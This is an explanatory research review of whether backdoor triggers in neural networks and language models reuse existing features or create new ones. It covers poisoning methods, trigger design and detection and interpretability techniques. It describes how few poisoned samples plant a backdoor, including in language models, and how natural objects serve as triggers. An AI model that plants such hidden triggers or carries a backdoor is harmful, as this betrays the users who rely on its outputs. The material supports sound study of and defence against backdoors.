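# Do backdoor triggers use features a neural network already has, or new ones it learns?

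## Backdoors, features and the question

A neural network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which causes it to do something an attacker chose, called the target behaviour. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the attack on a classifier of American road signs. Adding a yellow square about the size of a sticky note to pictures of stop signs made the network classify 90% of them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within a percentage point of that of a network trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign with a real sticky note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

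A backdoored network learns its hidden rule during training, from examples the attacker has tampered with, and stores it in its weights. Researchers disagree about how the rule works there. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) based a defence on the intuition that the feature-extracting layers learn new features that detect the trigger, and that the later layers learn to give the wrong answer when those features appear. On another account, the trigger takes over components the network already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested both accounts in language models and favoured the second. For image classifiers, *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) noted that there was no consensus on how a backdoor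 sits in a model's structure. The answer matters for detecting backdoors, because a search for components added by a backdoor can succeed only if the backdoor adds them.

Some of the disagreement is verbal. "Feature" has several meanings, and a backdoor has several parts.

### Planting a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which requires access only to the training data. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks a target class, such as "bird", and a trigger, such as a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels in one corner. They paste the pattern onto a few randomly chosen photographs, relabel these as birds and put them back. The victim then trains a classifier in the usual way, adjusting the weights until the network predicts the given labels. The altered photographs have only the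 pattern in common, so unless the network memorises each one, it can get their labels right only by responding to the pattern. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced this attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that 75 altered photographs (0.15% of the training set) were enough.

The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour occurs. For a classifier, Turner and colleagues write it as

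Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test image with correct label y, T adds the trigger, f is the trained classifier and t is the target class. The condition y ≠ t leaves out real birds, which a good classifier would call birds with no backdoor at all. A high rate means little alone, since a network that called everything a bird would score 100%. Accuracy on clean inputs also has to stay about where it was.

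This is dirty-label poisoning because the attacker changes labels, and anyone who looked through the data might notice a dog marked "bird". Clean-label poisoning alters only correctly labelled examples and keeps their labels. Turner and colleagues first tried putting the pattern on real members of the target class, but even with a quarter of the class patched, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. A patched bird still looks like a bird, so the pattern adds almost nothing that helps to predict the label. The attack worked once they made the images harder to recognise, for instance by adding small changes computed to mislead a separate classifier. With 75 such images, it passed 50% success for half the classes. Whether a network learns a trigger seems to depend on what else in the example already predicts the label.

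Language models learn to continue text, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase precedes the target behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents reliably planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

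### What "feature" can mean

A data feature is a property that an input has or lacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function φ from inputs to {0, 1}. For example, "contains cat ears" gives 1 for a picture with cat ears and 0 for any other. Every trigger is a feature in this sense, with φ = 1 on exactly the inputs that carry it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) uses the same kind of function to describe a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks and switches to the attacker's task when the function equals 1. Both papers define these functions without referring to the inside of the network.

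A data feature is reused if the clean data already contain it and tie it to the target behaviour. It is new if only the poisoned examples do. There is a halfway case, in which the property is old and its tie to the target class is new, as when an attacker adds hats to pictures of cats. (Data features also differ in strength, roughly how fast a few more examples change the model's predictions, and in whether small changes to the input can flip them: stable features survive such changes, fragile ones do not.)

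Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature direction is a direction in this space that represents a property, so that inputs with more of the property have activations further along it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that networks represent many properties this way. It also reviews the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer can have more feature directions than dimensions if few are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, a layer can gain a direction without losing an old one. A direction is reused if the network would also have had it without the poison, and new otherwise.

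The question also applies to components, meaning single neurons or attention heads, the units in a language model that move information from earlier words to later ones. Gu and colleagues observe that an attacker would ideally add a second network to recognise the trigger, with a merging layer to overrule the first. But the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to make existing units recognise the trigger. Since no component is literally new, "new" can only mean that poisoning gave a unit a function it would not otherwise have had, and "reused" that the backdoor works through the function the unit had anyway. The Trojan attack, which *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* contrasts with BadNets' arbitrary patch, comes close to reuse by design. The attacker chooses some neurons, computes a trigger that activates them as strongly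 as possible, and retrains the network with that trigger.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list still more usages of "feature" and think the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The ambiguity matters in practice for backdoors because neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. One head could carry "this text is French" along one direction and the trigger's signal along another, in which case the backdoor would use an existing component but a new direction. Conversely, a patch that no clean image contains could push the activations along a direction the network already had. Saying that a backdoor "reuses existing features" therefore means very little unless one specifies which kind of feature.

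### Detector, signal, readout

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, point out that any triggered behaviour requires the network to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the intermediate layers and, near the output, convert that signal into the behaviour.

The trigger detector responds to the trigger and not to similar inputs. It can be an existing feature if the trigger is an object that a clean classifier already recognises, such as a tennis ball, but an arbitrary string of Latin words probably needs a new detector. The carried signal can travel along the direction that normally represents the target class or along a separate direction. The readout can use the weights that normally turn evidence into an answer, or weights that training shaped only for the trigger. Familiar behaviour is weak evidence that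 a backdoor uses existing features. A model that switches to French when it sees the trigger could already write French, but the trigger may still produce the French words through a pathway that other inputs don't use.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's score for the target class is 2u − 1, where u is the network's evidence for the class, and the classifier chooses that class when the score is positive. Ordinary inputs have u = 0 and score −1, while true members of the class have u = 1 and score 1. An attacker can make an ordinary input score above zero in at least three ways.

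- **Case A.** The trigger adds 1.5 to u. The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2.
- **Case B.** Poisoning changes the score to 2u + 4v − 1, where v is a new number that is 0 unless the trigger is present. The trigger sets v to 1, and the score is 4 − 1 = 3.
- **Case C.** A new v again detects the trigger, but it has no weight of its own in the score. It raises u by 1.5, and the score is 2.

Case A uses an old signal and an old readout. In case B, everything is new. In case C, a new detector feeds an old signal and an old readout. The three cases look the same from outside because the network assigns every triggered input to the target class and leaves every clean input's score unchanged. Setting u or v to zero reveals the differences.

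| Score after the change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered input, nothing removed | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Triggered input, u removed | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Triggered input, v removed | no v | −1 | −1 |
| True member, nothing removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True member, u removed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| True member, v removed | no v | 1 | 1 |

In case A, the only way to remove the backdoor also destroys the network's ability to recognize the class. In case B, removing v eliminates the backdoor without harming the class, while removing u has no effect on the attack. In case C, a researcher who removes only u gets the same result as in A, and one who removes only v gets the same result as in B. Two careful groups could therefore study the same network, one removing u and the other v, and publish opposite conclusions.

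### Tests that follow from the example

The most direct test is to train a second network on the same data without the poison and show it the trigger. If its u also rises by 1.5, the trigger is a natural backdoor, one that works on a model trained on clean data, and poisoning added nothing. If its u does not change, poisoning has built a new connection from the pattern to u, even in case A. However, two trained networks differ in many ways. Lasnier and colleagues object that such comparisons mix up the trigger's own circuitry with whatever else poisoning changed, so they study a single poisoned model instead. Within one model, a researcher can show that triggered and ordinary inputs share a feature, but can only infer that the feature would have existed without the poison.

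Ablation, which means removing a direction or component as in the table, tests whether the behaviour needs the thing removed. It can miss a part's contribution when another part is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose the trigger raises u by 1.5 and sets case B's v to 1. The score is then 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. Removing u lowers it to 3 and removing v lowers it to 2, so the attack still works after either removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such arrangements to an OR gate and warn that real language models contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

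Steering means adding a direction to the network's activations and observing the effect. Adding 1.5 to u on an ordinary input gives a score of 2 in all three cases, even in case B, where the trigger doesn't change u. So steering along u shows that u can produce the target behaviour, but not whether the trigger uses it. Steering along v distinguishes case B from case C. With v set to 1 and u held at 0, case B scores 3 and case C scores −1.

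Activation patching copies a value that the trigger itself produced. The researcher saves the network's activations on a triggered input, then runs the network on a matching input without the trigger, replaces one activation with its saved value, and checks the output. Copying u gives an output of 2 in cases A and C but leaves it at −1 in case B. Copying v gives 3 in case B, and 2 in case C, where the network recomputes u from the copied v. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the untriggered run into the triggered one tests whether it is necessary. The result also depends on the comparison input. Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin triggers of the same length as the real one to isolate the response to that phrase from the response to Latin in general.

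Measuring the overlap of components takes less work. One list contains the components that matter for triggered inputs, and the other contains those that matter for the same behaviour on ordinary inputs. The Jaccard index is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 in case A, 0 in case B and ½ in case C, where the lists are {u, v} and {u}. Two lists of ten heads with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33, which is far above chance by Lasnier and colleagues' calculation. A mixed backdoor should give a middling score. The index cannot show whether a shared head carries one direction or two.

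All this assumes that someone has found u and v, but real networks do not label them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a chosen property from the activations, which gives a candidate direction for that property. The probe only finds a correlation, so the network may not use that direction. Joshi and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which probes identified parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, although erasing the information they relied on barely hurt the model's predictions. Probes can also miss a signal the network does use. Kulumba and colleagues found that probes trained to recognise French classed triggered text as English in layers where the signal that would produce French was present and affecting the output.

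Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a property to look for. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which researchers then inspect for directions they can interpret. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately from few directions, an objective that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls "only a proxy" for interpretability. The reconstructions also lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4 ran on reconstructions from a dictionary with 16 million entries, it performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

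For backdoors, the choice of text used to train the dictionary may matter more. Sharkey and colleagues describe dictionaries that generally lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests when trained on ordinary web-style text, but had one when trained on chats. A dictionary trained on text without the trigger has no examples from which to learn a trigger direction. In case C, it could show u and miss v, making the backdoor look like case A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions more generally that failure to find a clean feature does not prove that the model lacks the variable, since the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data may have been wrong.

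## Triggers made from features already in the data

Some backdoor triggers are features that clean data already contain. An attacker who uses one only adds a link between that feature and a label, and sometimes the data already contain that link too. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude from such cases that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

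Khaddaj and colleagues argue against treating poisoned examples as outliers. That approach comes from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from partly corrupted data and assumes that the uncorrupted points follow a distribution of known shape. If they follow a bell curve, for instance, a planted cluster far from the centre is easy to spot. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. A few hundred pictures with an odd property and a shared label could come from an attacker or from the way someone collected the pictures. A detection method that sees only the finished dataset has to give the same answer in either case, so it will be wrong in one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples rather than a proof.

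### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

For the first example, they used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated images of hats, pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every label is correct and hats are ordinary objects, so the altered pictures look much like photographs of cats whose owners dressed them up.

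A tennis ball can act as a trigger without anyone tampering with the classifier. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar case from Yingqi Liu's group, who found that pasting antlers onto other CIFAR-10 images makes classifiers more likely to label them "deer".

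By the earlier definitions, antlers and tennis balls are reused data features, an arbitrary patch is a new one, and the hats fall in between. Under the indistinguishability argument, all of these belong together because a defender who inspects the finished dataset sees, in each case, a property that correlates with a label.

### How strong a feature is

Existing defences make assumptions about backdoor attacks, for example that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, and they define strength exactly.

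The support of a feature φ is the set of training examples with φ = 1. Take one example z from the support, leave it out, and train a model on a random subset S′ of the remaining data. Let f(z; S′) be the model's margin on z, meaning the score it gives to z's label minus the highest score it gives to any other label. For a dirty-label poisoned picture, z's label is the one the attacker chose, so a positive margin means that the backdoor works on z. The output function g(k) is the average margin over all such z and all subsets containing exactly k examples with the feature. The strength is the gain from one more:

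s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose five training images carry a patch and the attacker's label, and five others show grass. If one image is held out, a model can be trained on zero to four of the others in its group.

| Examples with the feature, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, g(k) | −4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch, s(k) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Grass, g(k) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
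| Grass, s(k) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

At k = 1 the patch is twenty times as strong as the grass. At k = 3 the model has nothing more to learn from the patch, so the patch's strength is zero and the grass is the stronger feature.

To measure these quantities on real data, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 images), changed their labels to class 0, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. A typical model therefore trained on about 250 images with the square, give or take a few dozen by chance. As that number increased, the margin on held-out images with the square rose steadily, while the margin on clean images did not change.

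A real defender doesn't know which images carry the trigger and can't test every possible group. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's margin on one example from which examples were in its training set. Each training example's weight in the formula is its estimated effect on that margin. The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight that examples with the feature have on one another's margins, minus the average weight that all other examples have on those margins. They prove that this approximation is good whenever the formulas predict well.

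They tried the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. They first gave the method the true list of poisoned examples and checked whether poisoned images raised the margins of other poisoned images more than those of clean images. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for random guessing.

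In the second check, the defender did not have the list and had to find the group of images that most raise each other's margins. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Khaddaj and colleagues used a greedy search that swapped images in and out of a candidate group, starting from 1,000 random groups for each of ten sizes. Each image's score reflected how often it ended up in the final group. They then deleted the top-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in setup 2) and retrained.

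| Setup | Share poisoned | AUROC, true list | AUROC, search | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 88% | 0.8% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9, then 99.34 | 92.3 | 96% | 1.4% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 99% | 2.3% |
| 5. Clean-label, images perturbed | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 16% | 0.9% |
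| 6. Clean-label, images perturbed | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 59% | 0.8% |
| 7. Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 26% | 3.6% |
| 8. Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 51% | 3.4% |

The near-perfect numbers in the third column show that triggers in these datasets are strong features, but they were computed with the answer already known. The search column is a fairer measure of detection, and its numbers are noticeably lower for setups 3 and 4. They were still high enough for the deletion to work, though clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

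Setup 2 failed at first because, as the toy example suggests, the models were trained on so many poisoned images that adding more no longer changed the margin. Half the data included about 1,250 of the setup's 2,500 poisoned images, and the measured strength was essentially zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained each model on 30% of the data instead, which included about 750 poisoned images, the strength was well above zero and the AUROC rose from 60.9 to 99.34. Setup 4 has the same number of poisoned images but a different trigger, and it did not have this problem, so the point at which the margin stops changing depends on the trigger as well as the number of poisoned images.

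### Is the trigger really the strongest feature?

The exact assumption is that at k = αp, where p is the number of poisoned examples and α is the fraction of the data each model trains on, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with the same support size by at least some fixed amount. The justification is that a model trained without poison must do badly on the attacker's labels, or it would already count as compromised, while a model trained with all the poison must do well on them, or the attack has failed. So g must rise somewhere between 0 and p.

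It doesn't have to rise at αp, though, and in setup 2 it had already risen before that point, so a backdoor that succeeded 96% of the time had no measurable strength. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose this because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender, who wouldn't know that, would have to try several fractions without knowing which one gave the right result.

There is also a reply to doubts about the assumption. If some other feature in the data is stronger than the trigger, that feature would itself make a more effective trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the attacker's trigger instead.

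This reply has a gap, because a trigger has to work on images from other classes, and strength does not measure this for natural features. Strength is an average over training images that contain the feature along with other content. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a few more pictures of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it. That does not mean an attacker could make the network label a lorry as that breed by adding part of the dog to the picture.

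Where a backdoor came from can also matter. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *EX-RAY* that any model that separates two similar kinds of bird will have natural backdoors between them, and that its makers should not be blamed for this. On their view, a user can keep such a model and treat its answers with caution, but should discard a model with a planted backdoor because it is malicious. A defence that deletes the strongest feature regardless of its origin does not help the user tell these two kinds of model apart.

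### Backdoors in clean models

Tennis balls and antlers are anecdotes. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, went looking for natural backdoors systematically. They collected 20 published types of backdoor attack and 54 models that other people had trained normally and put online: 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers. For each kind of trigger, they searched for a version that would already work. They found 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model. (A 2022 preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, gives the same total for 56 models.)

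Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by three conditions. The model must be accurate, a single trigger transformation must send most inputs to the chosen class, and the change must be small enough that a person would still classify the input as before. Since they could not have people judge the changes, they replaced the last condition with a size limit. A trigger passed if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. The size might be the number of altered pixels for a patch, or a distance between image styles for a photo filter. They searched for triggers by optimisation, starting with some pattern, measuring how far the model was from the desired wrong answer, adjusting the pattern, and penalising it as it neared the limit.

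A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the picture, made a clean ImageNet classifier from the official PyTorch website assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch used for comparison had five times the area. In a clean model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" made the model misclassify 90% of test reviews.

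"Composite" triggers succeeded 99.95% of the time on 20 CIFAR-10 models, but a composite trigger replaces half the picture with part of another image, so it is doubtful that a person would always keep the original label. Tao and colleagues themselves find the result unsurprising. The total of 315 backdoors also reflects how hard they searched, since three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 in the same downloaded models, all of them patches.

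One type of attack, WaNet, had no natural counterpart. Its trigger slightly warps the whole image, and the best warps the search found worked on only 31.5% of inputs on average, compared with 88% for patches. Tao and colleagues suggest that such distortions do not occur in the real world, so clean training does not teach a model to respond to them. If so, a successful planted WaNet backdoor must depend on a sensitivity that poisoning created.

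Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the dataset. Triggers built on three CIFAR-10 models mostly worked on more than 70% of inputs to other models with different architectures. They also trained three models on different random 80% samples of the data, and patches made for any one of them succeeded at least 81% of the time on the others. These patches were all mostly blue. Architecture matters somewhat. A trigger built on a vision transformer (a network that compares patches of an image through attention) worked 72% of the time on a conventional network, but triggers rarely transferred in the other direction. Training settings matter less. Smaller batches lowered the triggers' success rates by about 20 percentage points, to around 50% or above.

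They suspect that models pick up superficial regularities in the data. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead attribute their own triggers to the features that define a class, such as an elephant's tusks and trunk. Without using or changing the target model, they train several substitute models on part of the same public data and build a trigger that works on all of them. On unmodified models, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and 70.3% for ImageNet. Both explanations could be right, since the first group searched for small changes and the second deliberately allowed larger ones. Tao and colleagues' trigger for the transformer resembled its target class, while the one for the conventional network looked like random pixels.

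Either way, the model reuses what it learned from clean data both to detect the trigger and to map it to an output.

It is less clear how dangerous these natural backdoors are compared with planted ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe tests from a US intelligence programme on finding backdoored models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They optimised patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers, using the same size and position as the polygons that had been planted as triggers. The planted polygons worked almost every time, but no optimised patch of this size passed 80% success, except where the optimisation had recovered a planted trigger. They conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack".

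This result is less favorable to natural backdoors than Tao and colleagues', and the conditions were harder. Many of the sign classifiers had been through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes, and the patches had to work in simulated rain and fog. Tao and colleagues also found that strong adversarial training pushed natural patches over their size limit, though it cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 76% to 56%. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in large language models.

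### Everyday objects as planted triggers

An attacker can also use an object already in a dataset as a trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for suitable objects in ImageNet and Open Images, a collection whose labels list all the objects in each picture. They built a graph in which each point is an object and each line shows how many pictures contain both of the objects it connects. A good trigger has many connections, because it has to appear alongside many different objects. Their search found jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs.

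Planting the backdoor required changing only labels. Pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas keep their labels unless someone in the picture is wearing jeans, in which case they get the target label. Despite the paper's title, these models are poisoned, and "natural" describes the trigger, since the jeans were already in the pictures. With Open Images, the resulting classifiers gave the target label to 68% of pictures containing the trigger and got 72% of clean pictures right. Classifiers trained without the relabelling gave the target label to 0% of pictures containing the trigger and got 79% of clean pictures right.

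Wenger and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last few layers, so all the networks could very likely recognise jeans before the attack. But jeans did not lead to the target class until the poisoning. The poisoning plausibly linked an existing jeans detector to that class, though nobody examined the inside of these networks to check.

A property that appears in clean data doesn't necessarily make a good trigger, because it also has to be easy for the network to pick out. Wenger and colleagues poisoned a fifth of their training data to make jeans a trigger, while Turner and colleagues needed 0.15% for a corner pattern that no clean photograph contains. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but jeans may be harder to learn as a trigger because they vary in shape and position more than a fixed pattern does. A more recent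 attack fits this explanation. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) also changes only labels, not images, but it uses a generative model to search the dataset for a naturally varying pattern whose presence is easy to distinguish from its absence. With a trigger chosen this way, poisoning as little as 0.1% of the data was enough.

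### From the data to the network

The indistinguishability argument is about datasets and does not carry over to the networks trained on them. To a defender who makes no assumptions, the pasted hats and a red square in the corner are both just properties that go with a label. But ImageNet has several classes of hat, so training on it encourages a network to represent hats whether or not anyone poisons the cat images, while nothing similar encourages it to represent a red square in one particular corner. Two datasets can therefore be equally hard for the defender to judge and still produce backdoors that work differently within the network.

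Natural backdoors show that a network trained on clean data can already respond to small input patterns with wrong answers, so a backdoor could work entirely through existing features. But this doesn't establish how planted backdoors work. Researchers find natural backdoors by searching for patterns the network already responds to, whereas an attacker who poisons data usually picks the pattern first and relies on training to produce the response. Wenger and colleagues' objects had no effect before poisoning, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume the same when they require g(0) to be low. For an ordinary planted trigger, then, poisoning must have changed the network, though it may have added a whole new pathway or only linked the pattern to an old one.

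Among Reese and colleagues' patches that worked on more than 80% of images in poisoned models and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the label the attacker had chosen. Most of these looked like the original polygon. The patches that did not overlap with a planted trigger in this way succeeded about as often on poisoned models as on clean ones. Poisoning seems to have added a way to fool the models and left the natural ways roughly as they were.

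Liu and colleagues examined the neurons inside the networks. Their method first uses a scanner to find a patch that makes the network classify images of one class, the victim, as another, the target. It then uses a form of activation patching to identify the smallest set of neurons for which copying values from target images into victim images changes the answer to the target class, and copying in the other direction changes it to the victim class. These neurons normally distinguish the two classes. A second search does the same for victim images with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap enough, the method classifies the patch as natural, meaning that it works through the ordinary differences between the classes.

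In a clean sign classifier, two classes were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. The scanner's patch resembled the target's symbol, and the two sets of neurons overlapped a lot. In a poisoned sign classifier whose trigger was a purple polygon, the two sets overlapped little.

The pattern held across most of the models. In one round of the TrojAI competition, the scanner flagged 254 of 276 models with polygon triggers and 218 of 552 clean ones. Liu and colleagues' method judged the patches natural in 199 of the 218 flagged clean models. It judged that the patch worked through different neurons in 198 (78%) of the 254 flagged poisoned models. That share was between 70% and 85% in the other rounds and for photo-filter triggers.

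This is the most direct evidence so far that planted triggers usually do something other than imitate the target class. But the percentages depend on the chosen overlap threshold, and the patches are the scanner's reconstructions, which may miss part of what the real trigger does. As with the Jaccard index, overlapping neurons don't guarantee a shared signal. Separate neurons in one layer could also feed the same signal later in the network, as in case C of the worked example.

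The method passed one poisoned model as clean. In that model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. The trigger seems to have reused a distinction the network needed anyway, because the attacker's arbitrary choice of colour coincided with it. The method also made the opposite error, flagging a clean model as poisoned, when two classes were almost identical. Nearly any small disturbance could turn one class into the other, and a patch that did so resembled neither.

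Attempts to remove backdoors provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patches a scanner had found, then measured how large a patch had to be to work again. For planted triggers, the average size rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by one point. For natural triggers, the average size rose from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by almost three points. These results would make sense if natural triggers depend on features the classifier needs, but ten models is a very small sample.

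Tao and colleagues report that pruning neurons inactive on clean inputs, a standard defense against planted backdoors, hardly affects natural backdoors. However, they searched for new triggers after pruning, while researchers testing a planted backdoor normally check only whether the original trigger still works. A pruned model could therefore pass the usual test but fail this stricter one.

The division between planted and natural is not fixed either. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model with an extra penalty that made its activations on triggered images resemble those on real members of the target class. At moderate settings, the attack still worked 99% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 89% to 87%. At a stronger setting, their method could not reliably separate clean models from poisoned ones, but accuracy fell to 82%. An attacker who controls training can therefore push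 a backdoor towards existing features, but ordinary poisoning does not seem to do this.

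## Stable and fragile features

Some triggers still work after small changes to the image that contains them, and others stop working. The terms for this difference come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced these errors to features that do predict the label but that a small change can flip.

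### What makes a feature stable

Ilyas and colleagues work with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. For them, a feature f is a function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some ρ > 0

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. To define stability, they let an adversary choose the worst change δ to each input from a set Δ of allowed changes. A useful feature is stable if it still correlates with the label afterwards, so that for some γ > 0

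E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature that fails this test for every γ is fragile.

Suppose one pixel in a picture is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The picture also has a 10 by 10 block of pixels, where the label shifts each pixel by only 0.05 and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each pixel alone is nearly useless, but the sum of all 100 has a signal of 5 and noise of 5, which gives a usefulness of 5/√50, or 0.71. The last column of the table is for an adversary who can slide the picture sideways by one pixel. It assumes that the lone pixel's neighbour is +1 or −1 at random and that the block's surroundings contain only noise.

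| Usefulness | No change | Every pixel may move by 0.1 | Picture may slide by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strong pixel | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Faint block | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.54 |

Small changes to the pixel values reverse the faint block's signal, because a hundred of them add up to 10, twice the size of the signal. Sliding the picture leaves nine-tenths of the block in place but loses the single pixel. Whether a feature is stable or fragile therefore depends on which changes are allowed, and much of the disagreement about backdoors comes from researchers allowing different ones.

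### Learning from fragile features alone

To show that fragile features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a dataset in which every label looks wrong. They picked a new class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image that way, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that is still obviously a dog might be labelled "bird". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

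| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence because if all dogs are relabeled as birds, the visible features of dogs predict "bird" throughout training and then point to the wrong class on the test. The network can only do well by using what the perturbations added. With random classes, some stable features still help predict the labels and account for a little of the accuracy, according to work by Gabriel Goh that Ilyas and colleagues cite.

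In a companion experiment, they instead tried to remove the fragile features. They started from unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network's activations, just before its final layer, matched those for the original images. A new network trained on the results in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly hard to attack. When they matched the activations of an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

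The mislabelled dataset looks a lot like dirty-label poisoning because each image carries a small pattern and a label that doesn't fit. But unlike an arbitrary trigger, these patterns also help to classify clean photographs, which is why the network passed an ordinary test.

There is more agreement that these fragile features work than about what they are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that even initially sceptical groups replicated the results, and asks whether the features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of images, and called them shortcuts specific to one style of training.

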